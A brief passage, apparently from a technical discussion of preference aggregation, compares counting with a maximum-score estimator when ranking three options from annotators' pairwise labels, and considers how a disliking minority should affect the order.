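Counting preserves more of a minority's influence than the maximum-score estimator does, since every vote adds to an answer's total. In the example where A narrowly beats both B and C, the best order depends on why A's margins are small, which cannot be determined from the recorded labels alone. If hurried annotators overlooked A's advantage, A should come first, as in the maximum-score order. If about 40% of people really dislike A, while nearly everyone prefers B to C, there is a good case for putting B first, as counting does.
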